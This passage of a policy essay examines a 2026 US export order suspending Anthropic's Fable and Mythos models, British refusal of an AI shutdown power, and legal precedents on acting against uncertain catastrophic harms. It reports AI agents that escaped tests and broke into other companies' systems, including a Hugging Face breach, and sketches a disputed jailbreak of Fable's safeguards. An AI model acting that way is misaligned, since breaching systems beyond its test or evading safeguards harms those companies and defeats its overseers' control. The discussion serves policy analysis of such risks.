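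### Whether using a model is an export

The order also depends on a claim no court has tested, that a developer exports something when a person abroad gets an answer from its AI model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes the model's weights from its outputs and from access to the running model. The weights are the easiest to control, because anyone who has them can run a copy. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a rule about weights would affect few people besides the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

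The department's past positions make it hard to treat access alone as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on its website. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked it, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

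Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might reply. One argument concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this, and over time it can give away much of what makes a model valuable. However, the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

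The government has a better argument about the models' outputs. Export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable wrote working attack code for someone in Moscow, the code would cross the border just as it would if an Anthropic engineer had emailed it. But this argument supports restricting only particular kinds of answer. To justify cutting off all foreigners, officials would also have to show that Anthropic's classifiers could not block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about that. In his letter, Lutnick did not identify any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone build.

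The military intelligence rule only partly fits the order. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about hostile intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using that worry to restrict all foreigners, regardless of country. The House members also questioned, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether the department had carried out the interagency review and given the public notice that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control.

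Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the survey of existing federal powers, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock seems closer to the truth about access, particularly because the Supreme Court had ruled four months earlier that the lack of any comparable earlier use counted against the president's tariffs. The order looks much sounder legally when applied to an employee who handles the weights.

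Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada that had built its platform on Fable, is the only company known to have challenged the order in court. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises the complaint). A week later the controls ended, and Legion dropped the case. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the suit had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so the department remains free to use the same legal theory again.

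In a similar case in the Netherlands, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus in 2011 so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government told him that under European rules on goods and knowledge with military uses, he needed an export licence to send his paper to the American journal *Science*. Fouchier objected that this was censorship of basic research, which the rules exempt, but applied under protest in April 2012. The government granted the licence within days, and *Science* published the paper in June.

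Erasmus continued its legal challenge. In September 2013 a Dutch district court sided with the government, holding that the exemption for basic research did not cover Fouchier's work. In July 2015, three years after the paper was published, an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment on procedural grounds without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

The Dutch government had the simpler case on what counts as an export, because a manuscript sent to Washington plainly carries information across a border. Its demand was also far narrower, because it delayed one paper and let everyone else keep working. In both countries, though, the government got its way for as long as it wanted, and the dispute lost its urgency before a higher court could settle the law.

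### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

David Sacks gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that people could get around Fable's safeguards. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and when Amodei refused, the government "reluctantly" imposed the control. Sacks added that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly say that a way of operating it was not serious (quoted in New Kerala, 2026).

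The case for the order is stronger than Anthropic's defenders usually allow. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. Someone getting past those safeguards within days was reason to worry, even if they obtained nothing of value. Anthropic had also said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once. After the government forced it to act, the company produced a fix within three weeks.

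Anthropic replied that the technique had barely affected its safeguards. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws. The flaws Fable found were minor and already known. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. Before the launch, Anthropic, the government and outside testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

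Anthropic has the better evidence on the bypass itself. It named the models that could do the same work, while the government published no technical findings. The order's effectiveness (e in the earlier formula) was close to zero for this harm, because an attacker who lost Fable could use a rival model the same evening.

The order makes more sense as a response to a different risk, that someone would soon find a broader bypass and unlock abilities that only Mythos had. No rival model offered those abilities, so withdrawing Fable could have meaningfully reduced that risk. But Amazon's report was weak evidence that such a bypass was near. Officials may have had other evidence, perhaps from intelligence. If so, they did not share it with Anthropic, which could have used it to improve the safeguards.

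### How the order was made and ended

An emergency is a good reason to shorten notice, but the government had less need to hurry than the 90-minute deadline implies. It had helped test Fable for weeks, and products sold elsewhere already had the abilities described in Amazon's report. If officials spent Friday morning pleading with Anthropic, the company had a few more hours' warning than it admits, but that is still very little notice for taking down a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

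Lutnick's letter described the danger in general terms, as a risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. It gave no technical findings, and Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Officials could have sent the company a confidential written summary without helping any attacker, which would have given both sides specific claims to test over the weekend. Instead, they spent the weekend arguing in public about whether the jailbreak was "serious", a word that had no agreed meaning in the industry or the government.

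Anthropic has since proposed a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low for added ability. It might score higher for ease, since it needed little more than an ordinary request. A scale like this would have shown officials which claims to check first, though it would not have settled the dispute.

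The order's scope is harder to defend than its speed. It cut off Americans, although it did not mention them, as well as allied governments and companies that were using Mythos to repair their own systems. Amazon's report was about Fable's safeguards. Mythos users did not need a jailbreak to get hacking help, because Anthropic had deliberately given Mythos fewer safeguards and restricted who could use it. Officials had a separate reason for concern about Mythos, the disputed partner list, but they could have asked Anthropic to remove particular partners, as they apparently had with the South Korean company.

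There was almost no independent review of the order. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the statute that ordinarily governs judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the constitution. A court may therefore never examine the quality of the evidence. Anthropic did not sue over the order, understandably, since it wanted its best models back and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

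The letter also set no end date. The requirement applied "until further notice", and the House members had to ask what Anthropic must do to get it lifted and who would decide. It lasted eighteen days, far less than many emergency measures, and Lutnick deserves some credit for that. But it ended through private bargaining in which the government could keep Anthropic's models off the market indefinitely. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer risk crossing the White House.

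### The suspicion of retaliation

The government did not send a similar letter to any other developer. An administration official told Axios that other models did not meet the bar set by Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. This rule is coherent, and Anthropic had advertised Mythos as the most capable model for hacking. The rule fits the broader risk, but not the behaviour in Amazon's report, because much weaker models could reproduce it.

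Two weeks after the order, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. This suggests that officials were worried about capable models in general. But OpenAI received the request before its launch, while Anthropic was threatened with prosecution after its own.

Many people suspected that a grudge lay behind the order, because of a dispute that began that winter. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never applied to an American business. They also told all federal agencies to stop using its products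 and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military work.

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts. In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic again on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin called the government's record "slim" and found that officials had violated the company's constitutional rights and used national security as a pretext for punishing a critic. She also noted, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

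The federal appeals court in Washington, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and within its contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The majority thought the statute applied to what Anthropic does, whatever its motives. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending in early December.

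Neither court considered the June order, but the suspicion is still reasonable because Lin had examined the record and found that the same administration misused a security power against the same company a few months earlier. Hegseth added to the suspicion by celebrating the export control as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out of its building "forever", as Rozenshtein recounts.

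Other facts suggest that the order was not revenge. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, a different department issued the order, and that department dropped it within three weeks. A hurried decision by officials who already distrusted the company explains the evidence somewhat better than a planned punishment does. But the government cannot easily rebut the charge of revenge if it publishes no findings, and the next company to receive such a letter will have the same reason to wonder why it was chosen.

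## The case against emergency powers over AI

Many critics of the June order wanted a fairer procedure for issuing future orders, but others oppose giving governments this power at all. Some of these opponents think ordinary law and better defences would protect people with fewer drawbacks. The British government rejected a shutdown power on the grounds that one country cannot stop a technology that others continue to develop. Other opponents worry most about how officials, or anyone who hacked their systems, would use a shutdown mechanism.

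### Defending the target instead of restricting the tool

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute in Washington, criticizes the AI Kill Switch Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill immediately to stop a cyberattack, and expects officials to misuse it or cause unforeseen problems. He also warns of a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the legal minimum and stop there when they might otherwise have competed to be safer.

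Any safety rule can lull companies into thinking their precautions are good enough, but precautions have also failed under competition, without a federal kill switch law. According to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that their AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other companies' systems.

Thierer cites the drone industry as his example of overregulation. American officials demanded years of approvals, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. But those rules applied permanently to a whole industry. An emergency power burdens a developer much less in a year when it isn't used, mainly through the engineering needed to make a model easy to suspend.

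In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend that governments pursue "resilience" instead of emergency powers. This means acting in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong, whatever the cause. For example, a hospital that can restore its records within an hour is protected against both a teenage hacker and a runaway AI agent.

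A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives the history behind this. When worms, programs that spread themselves from computer to computer, began causing billions of dollars of damage, governments did not respond by restricting access to the internet. Software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Some of the testing tools could find flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, but defenders had the advantage because they had fuller access to their own systems.

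Kapoor and Narayanan would try to stop biological weapons at the steps after someone gets instructions from a chatbot. That person still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so a government can screen orders for synthetic genetic material and track dangerous supplies.

Britain has had some success with this approach. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that a central monitoring service has helped cut the time it takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

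Kapoor and Narayanan do not rule out emergency measures, but they want a stronger justification if a measure acts on predicted harm, restricts people who would not themselves cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order did all three. The Kill Switch Act would do better, because it waits for an incident and would have gone through Congress. Kapoor and Narayanan also direct most of their argument at lasting attempts to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands, which are much more ambitious than suspending one model for thirty days.

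Resilience works best when the harm is spread over a series of incidents. Companies learned from each computer worm how to survive the next one, and the economy kept running in the meantime. An engineered pathogen might spread around the world before anyone learned how to respond, and if a model permanently escaped human control, there would be no second chance to contain it. Screening orders for dangerous biological material can prevent an attack, but if it misses the first such order, the remaining defences are hospitals and vaccines.

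Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a misbehaving AI system would get far enough to cause a catastrophe. They argue that a system has to perform well in unimportant tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a bad one would fail early and its developer would redesign it. The Hugging Face breach is a problem for this argument because the agents broke into another company's systems during a test, although nobody had trusted them with those systems. But the damage was limited and companies can learn from it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

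Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some resilience measures, such as promoting competition and openly released models, might make it harder to control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They advise governments to pursue these measures cautiously and to improve their readiness to change course. This helps the case for emergency powers, because a government would need legal powers to change course quickly, and one without them would have to obtain them during the emergency.

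Restricting a model can also give defenders time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, though they think the delay would last a few months at most, because openly available models would catch up. A few months is long enough to repair a lot of software. But even if resilience works better than restriction, it won't protect anyone unless the government pays for the repairs and gets many agencies to cooperate, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the US federal government is bad at organising.

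*AI as Normal Technology* also objects on principle that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The belief that AI may escape human control is one such belief, so this is a serious objection to a general ban on training. But a developer that releases a dangerous model also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and reasonable people can reject the developer's belief that the model is safe. An order that follows a documented incident avoids much of this difficulty, because people who disagree about superintelligence can still agree that hundreds of agents attacked a company.

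### Britain's refusal

British ministers rejected a shutdown power for a more practical reason. Alex Sobel's amendment, printed in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have let a minister shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, in an emergency that threatened catastrophe. Lord Clement-Jones's later amendment was similar.

The Cabinet Office rejected the idea on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson added that companies were responsible for making their products safe and that the bill would strengthen Britain's cyber defences. Officials said they were still considering "targeted interventions", which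 would have to be proportionate.

In TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo also says that using a national switch to cut off access to a model in an emergency "will do little to protect you" from superintelligences created in the United States.

Critics are right that Britain could not stop an American company from training a model in Texas. But Sobel's amendment covered systems that people in Britain use or that run its essential services, and damage to networks. If agents running in a data centre near London were attacking hospitals, shutting down the data centre would stop those copies, whatever happened in Texas. Arab48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo thinks it better to have off switches than not, although he wants British politicians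 to concentrate on persuading the United States to slow AI development.

The formula from the magnitude argument shows why a partial power can be worth having. Suppose closing the data centre for a day costs £20 million and cuts the risk of a £10 billion attack by a tenth. The order is worth its cost if the probability of the attack is above 2%. Once agents in that building have started breaking into hospitals, the probability is far higher.

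The government sought some power over foreign developers in its own AI amendment to the bill, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates to 19 October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a more modest power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of such an incident, he said he might have to write to her. If ministers believe they can make demands of foreign developers, it is odd for them to cite the global nature of AI as a reason for having no power to shut down a building in Britain.

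Britain's dependence on foreign models is a better reason for caution. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. If a harsh British power made developers more reluctant to release models there, Britain's defenders would lose useful tools, and that loss should count against the power. Allowing officials to use the power only during an attack would probably reassure developers somewhat.

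The objection is much weaker for the United States, whose companies develop and run many of the leading models. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* criticises the June order for cutting off British users "without any warning". An order against an American model can take the most capable system out of use for a while, although Thierer is right that American law does not govern Chinese systems.

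On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four safeguards he wants other countries to accept, and the first includes being able to "step in" when an AI system goes wrong. This fits the government's view that Britain cannot solve the problem alone. But each country that signed would still need a way to stop a system on its own territory, and eleven weeks before Burnham's call, Britain had refused to create one.

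### What officials and intruders could do with the power

An emergency order usually names one company, so a government can easily use it to punish an opponent or help a friend. It could, for example, suspend a chatbot the week before an election to stop it answering questions about a scandal. Thierer calls a mandated switch over any information technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". According to Reason, a 2010 proposal for an American "internet kill switch" failed partly because people feared for free speech. The worry is not only theoretical, since Judge Lin found that the Pentagon used national security as a pretext against Anthropic.

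Compute controls also require surveillance to check that people obey them. For now, inspectors could concentrate on large data centres. If training comes to need only a roomful of chips, as Barnett warns it could, inspectors would have to look inside ordinary offices or track what people do on rented computers. They might then see the work of newspapers and opposition parties. Suspending a named model needs very little of this monitoring, so the objection applies far more to compute controls than to deployment bans.

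Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions to escalate as AI becomes more capable and cheaper to build. They ask supporters where they would stop, and whether they would forbid openly released models, require approval for every new model, or limit where AI researchers may travel. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions online. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. American officials also criminally investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software, before courts and later administrations relaxed the rules. These cases justify the question, but they also show legislators and judges narrowing restrictions that had gone too far.

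Even a government that treats every company fairly could end up with too much control over AI. If it can suspend any private model while running its own, it may become the only user of the most capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor see a dilemma, because containing a superintelligence may require central control, but protecting people from terrorists, autocrats and monopolies requires spreading power and making AI widely available. The US administration took a step towards central control when it had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6.

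Someone other than the government might also gain control of an AI kill switch. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls a mandated switch a deliberate vulnerability, and notes that AI agents are becoming part of banking, power grids and water systems. An intruder who triggered the switch could disrupt all of them. The article compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access.

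The comparison has weaknesses. CyberScoop concedes that the chip endangered people's secrets, while a kill switch endangers the services they use. The flaw that the cryptographer Matt Blaze found in the chip in 1994 also let users keep the encryption while blocking government access, so it is poor evidence that criminals would take over a kill switch. Developers that run models on their own computers can already switch them off, as Anthropic did on 12 June. Linking that ability to an outside authority adds risk because an intruder might forge an order. Requiring someone at the company to verify each order would reduce the risk but take a little time.

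CyberScoop also asks why a foreign government would run American AI agents if the US government can order them shut off. The question is fair, but the June order raised it even without a kill switch law.

Supporters of standby powers answer all these fears by arguing that unprepared governments improvise, with fewer limits, as the US government did in June. Sobel's amendment would have required a minister to report a shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and would have let a company ask the High Court for compensation if officials closed its premises for disobeying the rules. The amendment was refused, but British ministers could still improvise. The same bill contains powers to give directions for national security and brings data centres under its rules, so a frightened minister might try to use those powers.

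This reply works only if the new law replaces the improvised powers. An official who found the Kill Switch Act's procedure inconvenient could still use export controls instead, unless Congress prohibited that. Anthropic's October draft would prohibit it, and people who fear abuse have good reason to want a similar clause in any new law.

### How talk of an existential threat persuades

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed a theory of how governments come to treat some problems as emergencies, a process they call securitization. Someone, usually a political leader or official, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, such as a state or a way of life. If the relevant audience agrees, it will tolerate measures that would be unacceptable in ordinary politics, such as secrecy or rule by decree. The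 declaration alone is only an attempt, which they call a "securitizing move".

A speaker making a securitizing move typically describes an existential threat, a point of no return and a way out. The move is more likely to succeed if the speaker has authority on the subject. Waiting then looks reckless, and people who ask for hearings or more evidence seem not to have understood the danger. The authors generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people can bargain and change their minds, but accepted that securitization is sometimes unavoidable.

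Warnings about AI only partly swayed the British government in September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. LBC reports that Burnham then acknowledged "risks to national security". The government refused the emergency power in the same week.

Burnham's November statement has the usual elements: AI that could escape human control, a "dangerous tipping point", and an international agreement as the way out. Yet he proposed ordinary political measures, such as openness about risks and checks by independent experts. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had promised in October to "use every power at our disposal". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory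 power.

Definitions can also securitize AI. ControlAI campaigned for Sobel's proposal, and its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* highlights a definition of superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Accepting this definition means accepting, before any argument, that a superintelligence would be dangerous. Other supporters make emergency powers sound routine. MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, calls the American bill a "commonsense safeguard".

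Opponents of AI controls also frame the debate around security threats. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) presents the switch itself as the existential threat, and CyberScoop presents it as a danger to critical infrastructure. Warnings that regulation will let China win can have a similar effect, because they make ordinary safety rules seem too risky for the country to adopt.

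None of this shows that a threat is false. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde studied how people come to accept something as a threat, and deliberately set aside whether the threat is real. A captain who orders passengers into the lifeboats also announces a mortal danger, a shortage of time and a way out, whether or not there is a hole in the ship. Anyone who dismissed Hubinger's warning because of its form would also have to dismiss the Washington Examiner's.

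## How probable and how near the harm must be

Someone who accepts the magnitude argument will act on a one-in-a-thousand chance if the harm is large enough. Opponents of emergency powers usually want evidence of a particular danger that is close. Supporters of standby powers disagree with each other about when officials may act. The AI Kill Switch Act would require an incident before officials could act, while the FRONTIER Act would let them act on an imminent risk. Judges have faced the same question in cases about a feared revolution, an article on the hydrogen bomb, and a machine that a few people thought might destroy the Earth.

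### Dennis and Brandenburg

In 1948 US prosecutors charged the leaders of the American Communist Party under the Smith Act, which made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government by force or to organise a group that advocated it. The prosecutors alleged only that the leaders had conspired to organise a party that taught the need for a revolution, not that they had attempted one. A jury convicted eleven of them after a nine-month trial.

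Since 1919, American judges applying the First Amendment's protection of speech had asked whether a speaker's words created a "clear and present danger" of a serious evil. The appeal went to Judge Learned Hand, whose accident rule Richard Posner later borrowed. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States*, Hand asked how long a government that has discovered a conspiracy must wait before the danger counts as "present". He answered that courts should ask whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justifies restricting speech as much as is needed to avoid it. This test is his accident rule with lost freedom as the burden of the precaution.

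The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). Chief Justice Vinson, writing for four justices, adopted Hand's wording and said the government need not wait "until the putsch is about to be executed".

Vinson then made little use of the discount for improbability. He wrote that even a revolt with no hope of success would do enough damage for Congress to prevent it, so the probability of success was not the test. He thus combined the gravity of the government's fall, having called its survival the ultimate value of any society, with the probability of a mere attempt. One can defend this by treating the attempt itself as the evil, but a failed revolt is a much smaller evil than the fall of the government. As evidence of the danger, he cited the party's discipline, tense relations with communist countries and uprisings abroad.

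Prosecutors then charged many lower-ranking party officials. In 1957 the court overturned a group of those convictions because the trial judge had let the jury convict people for advocacy unconnected to action.

The court adopted a stricter test in a case about a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio who had invited a television reporter to a rally. The reporter's film showed hooded figures, some with guns, around a burning cross. The leader said that if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". A state court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to between one and ten years in prison.

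In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The severity of the threatened harm does not relax these requirements. If a speaker tells followers that they should destroy the power grid some day, prosecutors cannot argue that a blackout would kill so many people that a small chance of it in ten years is enough. Nor can they convict someone who calls for revolution this afternoon if the crowd is unlikely to act.

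The justices did not overrule *Dennis*. They said in a footnote that it had rested on the same principle, but that claim is hard to reconcile with what Vinson wrote. Justice Douglas wrote more candidly that *Dennis* had distorted the older test "beyond recognition", and that the threats in these cases had been loud but "always puny".

Imminence matters so much for speech partly because other people can answer a speaker. Justice Louis Brandeis argued in 1927 that if there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, the remedy is more speech. Discussion can't stop a model from copying itself to another server, so the reason for waiting until harm is imminent is weaker for a running AI system than for a Klan rally. *Brandenburg* is still a warning, though, about how easily judges exaggerated distant threats when the law allowed it.

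### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, asked the US Department of Energy to check the technical details of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had taken only a few undergraduate science courses and had pieced the design together from interviews and unclassified publications. He wanted to show that official secrecy protected very little. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, so the government went to court.

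Judges almost never allow a "prior restraint", an order that forbids publication in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), District Judge Robert Warren decided that Morland's article met this standard. Only five countries had hydrogen bombs, and he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid mistakes and get one sooner. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing publication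 "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He cited this "disparity of risk" as a reason for his order.

Warren gave no estimate of how likely annihilation was. For publication to lead to it, a country would have had to use the article, build a bomb sooner because of it, and then start a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. If each step had a one-in-ten chance, the chance of all three was one in a thousand, and the last step was surely less likely than one in ten. Warren rejected a proposal to appoint a panel of experts because he thought it would only add to the conflicting opinions. He also called the damage "immediate", although the only immediate effect of publication would have been to shorten some unnamed country's weapons programme by an unknown amount. In his favour, the order covered only the technical passages, and he saw no reason why the public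 needed them to debate nuclear policy.

The magazine appealed, and over the next six months the secret leaked. A researcher found a detailed government report on hydrogen bombs, which officials had declassified by mistake, in the public section of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. The government's sworn statements tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was broadly right, which outsiders could not otherwise have known. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter in which Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described a design he had worked out from public sources. The Justice Department gave up a day later, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case on 1 October, so no higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning.

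The article appeared in November, unaltered and six months late. Morland complains that most people who remember the case think he published instructions for building a hydrogen bomb in a garage. Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *Twenty Years After* (1999) describes the article as broadly conceptual, with some errors. It adds that a congressional committee had just published a warhead diagram that contained little more information than Morland's article and at least one of the same mistakes. India said it tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998, and North Korea said the same in 2017. Some experts doubt these claims, and no public evidence connects either programme to the article. Morland believes the article contributed to the anti-nuclear movement of the early 1980s.

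The lack of a disaster is weak evidence against Warren's ruling, because a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening usually doesn't happen. Hansen's letter is better evidence, because if a hobbyist could reach a similar design from public sources, stopping one magazine from publishing removed very little of the risk.

A judge would have more reason to stop a developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model than to stop Morland's article. Morland's readers would still have needed a national weapons industry to build a bomb, whereas someone who downloads a model can run it on rented chips. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) agree with Bullock and colleagues that courts may give weights less protection as speech, but they expect courts to protect research papers and training algorithms. An order to keep AI research secret would then have to meet the Pentagon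 Papers standard, and Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for restraining publication over a speculative risk, even an existential one.

Mark and Scher see a better prospect for limits on releasing models. In 2010 the Supreme Court let Congress stop Americans from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. But both groups had already killed a great many people, and the judges relied on that record. Mark and Scher recognise that the ruling applies much better to a model that helps terrorists make biological weapons than to one that might escape human control.

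### The collider that might destroy the Earth

Germany's Constitutional Court has ruled more directly on whether the size of a feared harm can replace evidence for it. CERN, the European physics laboratory, had built the Large Hadron Collider under the Swiss-French border. Physicists thought it might create miniature black holes. A German woman living in Zurich feared that one of them would grow and swallow the Earth, perhaps within five years. She asked the court to make Germany, a CERN member state, press for the collider to run at lower energies until experiments had disproved the danger.

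Most physicists thought the danger was not real, because they expected any miniature black hole to evaporate at once. They also had evidence that one would be harmless even if it lasted. Cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without destroying the Earth, and very dense stars survive such collisions too.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) accepted much of the magnitude argument, holding that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must protect people. If a scientific project could cause harm on an apocalyptic scale, current scientific knowledge must practically rule that harm out. If experts discuss a comprehensible way the harm could occur, or cannot fully exclude one, the state must take suitable precautions.

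The court still rejected the complaint. The woman was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", in the translation quoted by *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). Even the few scientists who took her scenario seriously claimed only that nobody had disproved their models, which depended on many uncertain assumptions. The court said that if citizens could demand that every warning be refuted by experiment, officials would have no way to tell relevant warnings from idle prophecies, and large experiments in basic research would become almost impossible. In terms of the threshold formula, a larger harm lowers the probability that a complainant has to show, but the complainant must still give some reason to believe the harm is that probable.

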